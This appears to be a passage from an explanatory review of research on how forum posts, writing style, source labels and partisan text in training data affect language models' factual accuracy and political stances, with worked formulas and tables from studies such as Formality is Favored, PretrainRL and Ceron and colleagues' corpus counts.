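The researchers compared two versions of the training data. In the first, A and B were truthful about every symbol and C about none. In the second, A, B and C were each truthful about two symbols, with little overlap. The table shows an example of each version. T means a writer usually used the true meaning, and F means the writer usually used the false one.

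| Writer | Truthful group | No truthful group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | T T T T | T T F F |
| B | T T T T | F T T F |
| C | F F F F | T F F T |
| G | T T T ? | T T T ? |

With a truthful group, G's record matches those of A and B, who both use the true meaning of the fourth symbol, so the model gave the true answer for G. It gave the false one for D, whose record matches C's. Without a truthful group, the writers most like G are A and B, who agree with G on two symbols but are wrong about the fourth. This is why the model gave the false answer for G in the actual experiment.

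The model saw true equations for all four symbols in both versions of the training data, but only the first version had the same writers supplying them every time.

The model also seems to have computed both answers before it output one. Just before it wrote an answer, a probe could read the true answer from its activations with at least 91% accuracy, and another could read the false answer with at least 79% accuracy. Probes for the answers to unrelated operations were only 24% to 48% accurate. If larger models work the same way, a little fine-tuning could change what they assert without teaching them new facts.

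The experiment is better controlled than one using real text could be, but it shows that a model can recognise groups of writers who agree, not that it can recognise truth. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would change nothing for the model. Conspiracy theorists who agree about everything could form as clear a group as scientists. Accurate claims about the world tend to fit together, which may give them an advantage that these equations lack, but the experiment doesn't test that. It also names the writer at the start of each equation, whereas a model reading a forum usually has to infer what kind of person is writing.

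The general idea doesn't depend on Alpaca or on these tiny models. Anthropic also describes a base model as a predictor of the documents it learned from, including forum conversations, and credits the idea to earlier researchers. It is still uncertain how far a single distinction between reliable and unreliable writers guides the answers of today's much larger assistants, which have had far more post-training than Alpaca.

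### Recognisable writers in a corpus

If the persona hypothesis is right, a developer should care about whether a model can recognise reliable writers as well as how many there are. In the earlier goldfish example, asking the question in the style of a reference page lowered the probability of the myth from 0.49 to 0.105. Suppose a program rewrites every page in the same plain style without changing any claims. The corpus contains as many correct answers as before, but the model can no longer tell the kinds of page apart, so it gives the myth a probability of 0.49 however someone phrases the question.

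Rewriting forum threads as flashcards, as the Olmo 3 team did, could have this effect on a small scale. So could removing usernames and vote counts, which people use to decide whom to trust. An expert and a crank in the same thread may write in the same casual style, and without those clues a model can distinguish them by little except their claims. A developer could keep the clues by putting a user's record or an answer's score in the text before each answer. This might help the model connect reliable answers across subjects, although people also upvote jokes and popular mistakes.

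The hypothesis is also a reason for caution about removing every unreliable source, because a model may need examples of both reliable and unreliable writers to learn the difference. Similarly, the models trained without toxic text became worse at recognising it. These predictions come from an experiment with invented equations, and testing them would require training matched models on real forum text with and without the clues.

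If reliable writers mostly have formal prose in common, a model could learn to treat formal writing as reliable, whether or not it is accurate.

### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

Language models can assign a high probability to some falsehoods that hardly anyone has written. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus that mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones. A model trained on it may associate "shoes are" with "red", pay too little attention to the brand, and describe brand B's shoes as red, even though every sentence in the corpus is true.

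To correct such errors, they continued training existing base models on pairs of true and false answers. They found the false ones by asking a model many questions of the same type, such as questions about composers, and collecting the wrong answers it gave most often. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [d(true) − d(false)]) + λ × L(true)

Here d is the change in the log probability of an answer since training began, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are settings. The first term falls when the true answer becomes more likely relative to the false one. But a model can do this by making the false answer less likely without changing the probability of the true one. The second term prevents this, because L(true) is the ordinary training loss on the true statement.

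On PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 13% to 38%. Training only on the true statements raised it to 30%, and using only the first term lowered it to 10%. Making common wrong answers less likely therefore helped only when combined with teaching the right ones.

The training questions also came from PopQA, so the improvement probably shows how well the model memorised facts it was taught rather than how well it would answer new questions. The training also lowered the model's score on a set of reasoning problems from 71.8% to 66.1%, although Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline overall. They used the model's answers to infer which facts were common instead of counting how often those facts appeared in its corpus.

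*PretrainRL* doesn't test popular misconceptions, which call for different changes to the data than errors about obscure facts. Many people have repeated the knuckle myth, and a developer could reduce its influence by removing their posts or making better sources easier to recognise. A model may give a wrong answer about an obscure composer that nobody ever posted, so there may be no false post to remove. The model needs to see the correct fact more often, and for some subjects a hobbyists' forum may be one of the few places where anyone has written it down.

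## When a forum post and a newspaper disagree

A model that has learned to treat formal writing as reliable should favour a newspaper over a forum post when the two contradict each other. To test this, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on contradictory biographies of people who don't exist. (This is a different team from the one that built DCLM.)

### Two biographies of the same invented person

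Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study and an employer. They made a second version of each person, changing all five facts. GPT-4 wrote 50 templates in each of several styles, and the researchers filled them in with these facts. In one pairing, the first set of facts appeared only in newspaper style and the second only in social-media style. Each person had five biographies of each kind.

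One of these people is Olivia Hamilton. In an example written in newspaper style, she was born in Nanjing and "embarked on a scholarly path at Stanford University, majoring in Wildlife Biology". In an example with spelling mistakes, she was born in Tokyo and "atended" the University of Minnesota for her "hiyer edukashun". A model could not have learned from pretraining which version is right.

The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on both versions together. They then gave it pairs of short, plain statements, such as two sentences naming different employers for Hamilton, and recorded which one the model found more probable. The pairwise preference score for style A over style B is

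Pr(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)]

Here s_A and s_B are the statements that match the facts in styles A and B, N is the number of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 50% means no preference. The score ignores the size of each win, so a pair with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 counts as much as one with 0.9 and 0.1.

The table shows how often LLaMA-2-7B favoured the first style in each row. The third column is the average for the other four facts.

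| Comparison | Birth date | Other facts | All five facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6% | 56.5% | 60.7% |
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5% | 55.7% | 59.5% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| Social media over novel | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.2% |

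The two formal styles beat the two informal ones, with almost no difference within each group. But much of the effect comes from birth dates. For employers, newspaper style won only 52.5% of the time against social media, which could be chance even if the test covered all 1,000 people. Dates may be harder to memorise because there were 67,200 possible birth dates and only 100 options for each other fact. A style that speeds up learning could therefore have a larger effect on dates.

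Newspaper style also beat social-media style in three other models, scoring 57.2% and 60.1% in two Chinese models tested in Chinese and 77.3% in Pythia-6.9B, an open English model. The preference was stronger in larger Pythia models. Pythia's high score may reflect less exposure to social-media text rather than a learned tendency to discount it, because its pretraining data, the Pile, has no collection of Reddit comments.

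Li and colleagues also rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel. If the model mainly matched the style of a question to the style of its training text, as the source-mixture equation suggests, the rewriting should have favoured the facts from the novels. The model still favoured the facts from newspaper-style text 64.8% of the time. The rewritten statements were single flowery sentences, which may have been too weak a clue. The researchers did not test statements worded like social-media posts, so a question typed in forum style might still bring out the forum's version.

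Alternatively, formal biographies may be easier to learn from. When the researchers trained models on one style at a time, with no contradictions, the models learned facts from newspapers and scientific reports faster and ended up more accurate on them. An ornate or misspelled sentence gives a model more to learn besides the fact. The social-media biographies were imitations written by GPT-4, and real forum posts may be plainer.

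### Agreement with other documents

Li and colleagues instead propose that during pretraining, a model can learn which features of a text tend to go with agreement with other documents. If claims in newspaper style usually match those in other documents, and claims in novels often don't, the model will learn more readily from text that looks like a newspaper. This resembles the truthful persona hypothesis, but the model only needs to detect agreement with the rest of the corpus.

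To test the idea with a feature that had no history, the researchers invented two groups of newspapers, A and B. They began each biography with "According to" and the name of one of these papers. The fine-tuning data then covered two sets of people:

1. For the first set, a paper from group A gave one version of the facts and a paper from group B gave another. Further biographies, which named no paper, supported one version or the other. The researchers varied the ratio of support, for example 5:5 or 9:1.
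2. For the second set, there was one biography from each group and no other evidence. The researchers calculated the preference score only for these people.

The score was close to 50% when support was equal. When most of the supporting biographies agreed with group A, the model favoured group A's facts about the second set of people too, so it had applied what it learned about the newspapers to claims that no other document supported. The preference took about ten passes through the data to level off. It also appeared when every biography cited the same newspaper and the only difference was whether the issue number was above or below 1,000, so the model was not just memorising names.

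The same method could undo the preference for formal writing. When newspaper and novel styles had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when novels had nine times as much support, it reversed. Agreement can therefore create or remove a preference during fine-tuning. It is less certain that agreement created the original preference, because Li and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the experiment in pretraining.

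An earlier experiment reached a similar result using random strings of letters as sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with invented aliases. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements of who each alias was. Statements that began with one string always matched the answers, and those that began with another never did. They then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statements had begun with the reliable string.

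The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. When the researchers asked directly who an alias was, statements with a string the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable string, and this result remains unexplained.

They also made each string an accurate sign of its source's reliability only 95% of the time. The model then absorbed false statements from the usually reliable source more than it absorbed true statements from the usually unreliable one. So a model that learns to favour a good source can become more likely to adopt that source's mistakes.

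### What happens when other pages copy a forum's errors

In Li and colleagues' experiment, language models gave a source more weight because other documents agreed with it. All the facts were invented, so correctness had no meaning beyond that agreement. On the real web, documents often agree because one copied another.

Suppose forum users invent a story about goldfish, and nine websites repeat it for every one that corrects it. In a model's training data, the forum then agrees with 90% of the other pages on the subject. The mechanism that Li and colleagues describe could lead the model to give more weight to the forum's other claims, including ones that nobody copied. The model could also give less weight to a forum where specialists correct popular mistakes, because its posts disagree with most of what people write. Removing duplicates from a corpus would help with exact copies but could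 miss articles that retell the story in new words.

The way people are wrong matters as well as how often. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version of the corpus the errors were random, and in another they all followed the same false rule for each type of problem. The measure was

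share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

where the sum covers every error that the program generating the problems could have made. A model that just reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%. With 86 million parameters, the model scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against consistent ones. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on this corpus.

All the errors need to be added up because comparing only two answers can mislead. If ten users each misremember a date differently, each wrong date gets little probability, so the right one wins every pairwise comparison even if most users are wrong. Krestnikov withdrew some earlier conclusions for this reason. The problem doesn't affect Li and colleagues' preference score, since each person in their study has only two sets of facts.

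When the errors followed a consistent rule, the model favoured whichever version was more common. It preferred the false version in 72% of pairs when false versions made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Similarly, ten forum users who repeat the same rumour reinforce each other, whereas ten who make unrelated mistakes may do little damage. The experiments used maths problems, which are very different from forum threads, and in one variant correct answers kept a small lead over a single false rule. Still, the results give no reason to expect that training alone will remove a widely copied error.

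### Conflicting sources in the prompt

When an assistant searches the web, its prompt can include a forum post and a newspaper article that disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, handle such conflicts. The test used 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

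In one example, both tables describe a small business owner called Sarah Kim, but they give different birth dates. The researchers attributed one table to an invented government office, the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, and the other to a social media user such as @AthleticStub3286. They built the usernames to resemble the ones Reddit suggests to new members. Their measure was the change in probability when the sources appeared:

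preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

They presented each pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever table comes first or second.

On average, the models ranked government sources first and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media users about equally below them. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. But every model favoured a claim from any of these sources, even a random username, over one marked "No source available".

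All 13 models also favoured users with at least 1,000 followers over users with fewer than 100, and newspapers with a large circulation over those with a small one. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article numbers, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just choosing the bigger number.

Repetition changed the models' preferences much more than the type of source did. The researchers set one government table against a social media version that had extra support, and measured how far each model's preference moved.

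| Support for the social media version | Average change, percentage points | Version favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two users, with the table shown twice | 33.9 | Social media |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |

Showing one user's table twice was enough to make all 13 models favour it over the government's, while naming a second user without repeating the table made little difference. This is nearly the reverse of how they should weigh evidence, since repetition alone should not make a claim more credible but a second independent source should. A search tool that fetches three pages based on the same Reddit thread could therefore do more harm than one that fetches the thread itself.

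Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases they still didn't return to their original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and added an instruction to consider credibility. This cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources disagreed.

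The tables gave two equally plausible facts in identical form, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Real pages differ in style and detail, and an assistant can often check a claim against what it already knows. The results show how source names and repetition affect a model's answer when nothing else distinguishes the claims.

Other tests suggest that models detect information about reliability but don't always use it well. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), when "high" and "low" reliability labels on evidence were swapped, models appropriately adjusted their confidence and their decisions to search further in 49 of 50 comparisons. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models received an exam answer from a predictor described in the prompt as right 0% of the time. That should have ruled the answer out, yet both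 models became substantially more likely to choose it.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from estimating it correctly but failing to use the estimate. The prompt stated how reliable the useless predictor was, so the result with that predictor must come from the second failure. Labeling a forum unreliable may therefore not cancel the effect of including its claim in the prompt.

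### Labelling sources during pretraining

A developer can also put the source's name at the start of each training document, which gives the model a clearer clue than style does. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether this helps a model learn useful facts from a corpus full of junk. They trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information each model stored per parameter. In the main comparison, every useful biography appeared 100 times during training, with varied wording.

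Allen-Zhu and Li then added seven tokens of junk for every useful token. The junk was biographies drawn from 100 million other people, so each of these people appeared less than once on average. This reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20, even though each useful biography appeared as often as before. When a special token was placed at the start of every useful biography, the reduction shrank to a factor of 2. When each useful biography also appeared 300 times instead of 100, there was no reduction. The training data didn't explain the token, so the models must have learned that the text after it was worth remembering.

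Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org. But their junk did harm by using up capacity on facts too rare to learn, not by being false or contradicting the useful biographies. When they replaced it with facts about 1,000 people, repeated many times, the harm disappeared. A widely copied forum myth is closer to the repeated junk because it takes up little capacity, but it can still make a model's answers wrong.

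Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labels on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name before its text but did not train the model to predict this label. They left the labels out for the last 10% because a model trained only on labelled pages did badly without labels.

They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model this way on 160 billion tokens from the DCLM corpus. Its average score on ten tests was 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of unlabelled text. A model trained without labels needed 240 billion tokens to match it. Labels also helped on two other corpora and at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

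The score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is the closest evidence here on whether labels reduce the harm from popular myths, but it is weak. With 817 questions and one training run per method, the 3.3-point gap could be due to chance. Unlabelled models also reached 37.8% with either more text or stricter filtering. TruthfulQA and one science test, OpenBookQA, account for 85% of the overall gain.

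Labels had a clearer effect when Gao and colleagues used them to steer the finished model. They put a web address before each question, gave no worked examples, and compared the scores on four multiple-choice tests.

| Address before the question | Science, easy | Science, hard | Common sense | OpenBookQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan's message boards | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
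| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

With the same parameters, the model gave better answers when given the trivia site's address than when given 4chan's. Wikipedia's address also made the model's writing much less toxic. In the source-mixture equation, the address changes the model's estimate of which source it is continuing, and therefore its answers.

Labels can help training even when they are meaningless. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random code, the average score stayed at 56.7%. The labels seem to help because they group pages from the same source. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful groups, or may just organise what it learns better without distinguishing them by quality. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

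### Whether labels make poor sources less harmful

These results suggest that labels can help a model distinguish sources, and that a user or developer can then ask for answers like those of a better source. They don't show that a model trained on labelled forum myths stops repeating those myths when the question has no label.

The earlier goldfish example shows why. A model that has perfectly learned that mixture of forum and reference pages gives the myth a probability of 0.05 after a reference label and 0.6 after a forum label. After a neutral question with no label, it still gives the myth a probability of 0.49, because labelling doesn't change each source's share of the mixture. To improve the unlabelled answer, a developer would have to add a trusted label to users' questions, change the mixture, or use post-training to make the model answer like the better source by default.

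A domain name is also a crude label for a forum. All subreddits share the same domain name, whether their moderators demand references or their members mostly post jokes. Full addresses include the subreddit's name, but the evidence is mixed on whether they help more than domain names. Gao and colleagues found almost no difference in average scores, while *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that full addresses helped more. Neither comparison tested whether a model could tell careful subreddits from careless ones.

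Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that web addresses sped up training but quality scores offered no clear benefit, so a developer can't assume that rating quality directly would work as well. The addresses improved test results only when the prompts were longer, which may limit their value for the short questions people often type. Gao and colleagues' main results also came from prompts with five worked examples.

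Labels could make some errors worse. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model readily absorbed false statements from a source that was usually right. If a newspaper reprints a rumour from a forum, the rumour acquires the newspaper's label, and a false post planted on a trusted site likewise carries that site's label. Researchers could test this directly by training matched models on the same contradictory claims, with and without labels, and then asking unlabelled questions about them. The test should include claims on which the forum is right and the newspaper is wrong, because otherwise a model that always repeats the newspaper's version would look perfectly accurate.

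## Partisan subreddits and the political stances of models

People on political forums argue mostly about questions with no agreed correct answer, such as whether rich people should pay higher taxes, so researchers can't score a model's answers to them for accuracy. They instead measure the model's stance, a consistent tendency to support or oppose a policy across many wordings of the question, and look for a link to the politics of the training text. Some have trained models on partisan text to see whether the models' stances change. Others have compared the stances of finished models with those in their training corpora, which takes fewer resources, but any link they find could have other explanations.

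### Scoring a model on the political compass

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, trained models on posts from left-wing and right-wing subreddits. They measured the effect with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers". A person gives each statement one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The test turns the answers into a social score and an economic score, each a weighted sum:

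score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆₂a₆₂

Here aᵢ is the answer to statement i and wᵢ is the statement's weight, which differs between the two scores. Both scores run from −10 to 10. On the social scale, negative numbers are liberal and positive numbers are conservative. On the economic scale, negative numbers are left-wing and positive numbers are right-wing.

The researchers used a different method to turn each of their two models' output into these answers. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, fills in missing words instead of writing replies. They showed it each statement, followed by a sentence of the form "I … with this statement", and looked at the ten most likely words for the gap. They compared the total probability of words like "agree" and "endorse" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". If the agreeing words led by more than 0.3, the answer counted as strong agreement,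 and a smaller lead counted as agreement. They treated disagreement the same way. The other model, GPT-2, wrote replies, and they used a separate program to determine whether each reply agreed with the statement.

The cut-offs can turn a small change in probability into a large change in score. If the agreeing words total 0.26 and the disagreeing words 0.25, RoBERTa counts as agreeing, but moving 0.02 from the agreeing words to the disagreeing ones makes it count as disagreeing. A model that is close to the boundary on many statements could move far across the compass with only small changes in its probabilities.

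### Training on six partisan corpora

Feng and colleagues built six corpora of similar size, with left, centre and right versions of both Reddit and news. For Reddit, they used earlier researchers' lists of left-leaning and right-leaning subreddits. Their "centre" Reddit corpus came from subreddits that aren't about politics, so it isn't a sample of moderate opinion. They sorted the news articles using ratings from AllSides, a website that classifies outlets by political leaning. They also removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, which probably made the partisan Reddit text milder than the subreddits themselves. They then continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each corpus separately.

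Training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit text moved its social score from 2.97 (moderately conservative) to −3.03 (moderately liberal), a shift of 30% of the scale's length. Left-leaning text generally moved models to the left and right-leaning text to the right, but most of the shifts were small. Feng and colleagues also tried to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa on a larger amount of partisan text and for more passes. Its social score fluctuated without approaching either end of the scale, and its economic score stayed near the centre.

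The paper reports that Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, compared with 0.64 for news. Reddit changed the economic score by an average of 0.90, and news changed it by 0.61. The paper concludes that news has more influence on economic values, but by its figures Reddit moved both scores more.

The averages are also hard to interpret. The shift of 6.00 from left-leaning Reddit alone would bring the average for three Reddit corpora to at least 2.00, so 1.60 can't be the average size of the three shifts. Perhaps shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, or the average covers additional runs. The comparison suggests that Reddit influenced RoBERTa more than news did, but the two averages are weak evidence for this.

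Feng and colleagues also split every corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. Most models trained on the later text were further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text. One exception was RoBERTa trained on right-leaning Reddit, which was further left on economics with the later posts. Feng and colleagues wonder whether it had picked up anti-establishment feeling about the economy.

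This is good evidence that partisan forum text can change a model's political answers, because each comparison starts from the same model and changes only the text. It doesn't show how much the same posts would matter as a small part of an ordinary pretraining corpus, because both models had finished pretraining and were then trained on only one kind of partisan text. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

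Training on text chosen for its politics can shift the political stances of newer models considerably. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes RightWingGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on 6.8 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with a pretraining corpus. It moved to the right on all four political tests it was given. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers to economics questions. The model's answers shifted in the same direction on topics the training text was not about, including criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Mixing in generic data did not remove the effect.

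Fine-tuning a model on answers with a single slant gives it a much more consistent signal than training it on a subreddit, since even partisan subreddits contain jokes, quotations from opponents and arguments about the moderators. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on real replies from political subreddits, but it tested whether the model could write convincing partisan comments. A model can learn to imitate a partisan on request without changing how it answers a neutral question.

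### Detecting hate speech and misinformation

Feng and colleagues also tested whether partisan training affects tasks with labelled answers. They fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to recognise hate speech, using two versions of one dataset, and misinformation, using statements fact-checked by PolitiFact. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each kind of example, so guessing gives 50.

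| Further pretraining | Hate speech, by identity | Hate speech, by demographic | Misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 89.30 | 86.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 89.87 | 86.01 |

Hate-speech detection hardly changed. Misinformation detection fell by 2.8 points after training on right-leaning Reddit text and by 1.0 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. The text's political leaning mattered more than its source. Models trained on right-leaning text scored about 2 points below those trained on left-leaning text from the same kind of source, while models trained on Reddit scored 0.5 to 0.8 points below those trained on news with the same leaning.

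RoBERTa was learning to predict one fact-checker's labels, and text that resembles the fact-checker's subjects and vocabulary could help with that whether or not it is accurate. The results therefore don't show that right-leaning posts made the model worse at telling true from false in general. Feng and colleagues also warn against treating the results as a verdict on any community.

The averages hide differences between targeted groups. After training on left-leaning Reddit, the model scored 89.84 on hate speech against Black people and 85.13 on hate speech against white people. After training on right-leaning Reddit, it scored 88.03 and 86.86. Feng and colleagues summarise that left-leaning models are better at spotting attacks on minorities, while right-leaning models are better at spotting attacks on dominant groups, including men. Right-leaning Reddit is an exception for men, with the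 worst score of the four corpora (83.69), while right-leaning news produced the best.

In misinformation detection, left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the reverse held for right-leaning models. Combining the partisan models into an ensemble raised the misinformation score to 90.88, above the original model's. The researchers credit the variety of perspectives, but ensembles often beat single models anyway, and the researchers report no comparison with an ensemble of models that share the same politics.

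### Counting political documents in open corpora

Training models on partisan text shows how slanted text can affect them, but the political slant of ordinary training text was mostly unmeasured until Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues published *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They took large random samples from open corpora and had language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The first version covered the data for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and a September 2026 revision added the Pile, RefinedWeb and the data for Olmo 3.

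Most of the documents have no political slant. In the first version's sample of nearly 300,000 pretraining documents, the classifier labelled 4.2% as left-leaning and 1.5% as right-leaning. That version put the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents at nearly 3 to 1 in OLMo 2's pretraining data and about 12 to 1 in its example conversations. In the revised version, which used different corpora and classifying models, there are 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in pretraining data, and 4.5 to 6.3 in post-training data. Left-leaning documents were more common in every count, so the direction of the imbalance is much more certain than the exact ratio.

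The classifier makes errors that could push the ratio either way. In a test on news articles labelled by political experts, one of the models used in the revision identified only 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, so it may undercount left-leaning text. But pretraining corpora contain far more neutral documents than that test did. If 95% of a corpus is neutral and a classifier wrongly labels 2% of those documents left-leaning, the mistakes amount to 1.9% of the corpus, nearly half the share that Ceron and colleagues first reported.

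They also measured which side the documents take on eight policies. For each policy,

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. A value of 1 means that every document with an opinion supports the policy, and −1 that every one opposes it. The table applies the formula to their counts for three of the datasets.

| Policy | OLMo 2 pretraining text | The Pile | OLMo 2 example conversations |
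| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Liberal society, such as minority rights | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.56 | −0.47 | −0.53 |

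The post-training conversations are more one-sided than the pretraining text on six of the eight policies. They also contain fewer political documents. Only 104 of the sampled conversations take a side on migration, for instance, so their figure of −0.67 is based on much less text than the −0.17 for pretraining.

Finally, Ceron and colleagues asked the models about statements from European voting-advice websites, which help people find the party closest to their views. They compared each model's stances on the eight policies with the stances in its training data and found an average correlation of 0.88.

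### What a correlation over eight policies can show

Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, so even the 0.88 is imprecise. If the policies were a random sample of political issues, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.98. The correlation between Pythia and its training corpus, the Pile, was only 0.66, below the roughly 0.71 needed for statistical significance with eight points.

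The documents also mostly support the four policies in the upper half of the table and mostly oppose the four in the lower half. If a model completely supported the first four and completely opposed the other four, its stances would correlate with OLMo 2's pretraining text at 0.93, even if it had learned nothing about how strongly the documents favour each policy. A high correlation therefore shows mainly that the model and its corpus tend to support and oppose the same policies. It is weak evidence that the model has learned the corpus's degree of support for each one.

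The correlation also cannot show which corpus a model learned from. The stances of the pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, and those of the Pile and RefinedWeb at 0.997, so a model would match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

Ceron and colleagues say they found an association and can't establish a cause. Testing more policies wouldn't change that, because the researchers didn't alter the training text to see whether the model changed with it. Developers' choices in post-training or examples written by other models could also move a model in the same direction as the web text. The researchers still argue that the stances probably form during pretraining, since the base models already lean the same way as the finished ones and the correlation rises only slightly in later stages.

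In a more convincing experiment, a developer would remove enough documents to reverse a corpus's stance on migration, leave its stance on the other seven policies unchanged, and train a matched model on the result. If the model's stance changed only on migration, the documents would be the likely cause. If it also changed on welfare and the environment, that would look more like the general shift that Graham and colleagues produced in GPT-4.1.

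### Which sites the political documents come from

The left-leaning documents in OLMo 2's training data did not necessarily come from Reddit. Ceron and colleagues looked up the web addresses of the political documents in the model's pretraining and midtraining data and found that the largest numbers came from the blogging services BlogSpot and WordPress. The leading news sources on the left were *The Guardian* and *HuffPost*, while the right-leaning documents came more often from blogs and from smaller, newer sites.

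The table gives the percentages of political documents that came from blogs and news outlets among the 25 largest sources.

| Political documents | Blogs | News outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning, pretraining | 12% | 11% |
| Right-leaning, pretraining | 17% | 7% |
| Left-leaning, midtraining | 7% | 14% |
| Right-leaning, midtraining | 21% | 1% |

Forum text also contributes to the right-leaning side of these corpora, where the conservative discussion forum Free Republic is one of the more prominent sources.

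The appendix of the revised paper has no figure for Reddit. Its separate count of sources covers 94 news outlets, of which 74 lean left and 20 lean right. The count leaves out the Pile and the post-training data because they don't record web addresses. The appendix also lists the training data of seven open model families. Only Falcon2 has a separate Reddit collection, and the researchers did not sample it.

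Filtering may also have changed the political balance of OLMo 2's corpus, because much of the text passed through the DCLM classifier, which scores explanatory forum answers higher than news.

### Reward models that learned only facts

A model can also acquire a political lean from training that has almost nothing to do with politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train an assistant to prefer the high-scoring ones. They turned Pythia models of three sizes into reward models by training them to score true statements higher than false ones. The statements came from four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, school science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods they generated with other language models.

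They then gave the reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in length and style. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Three existing reward models trained on people's preferences also leaned left.

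Larger reward models usually leaned further left. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports a similar effect of size in open chat models, using a German questionnaire that compares a person's views with those of the parties in parliament.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean of their truth-trained models:

- The datasets might contain political material. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before the training runs in question.
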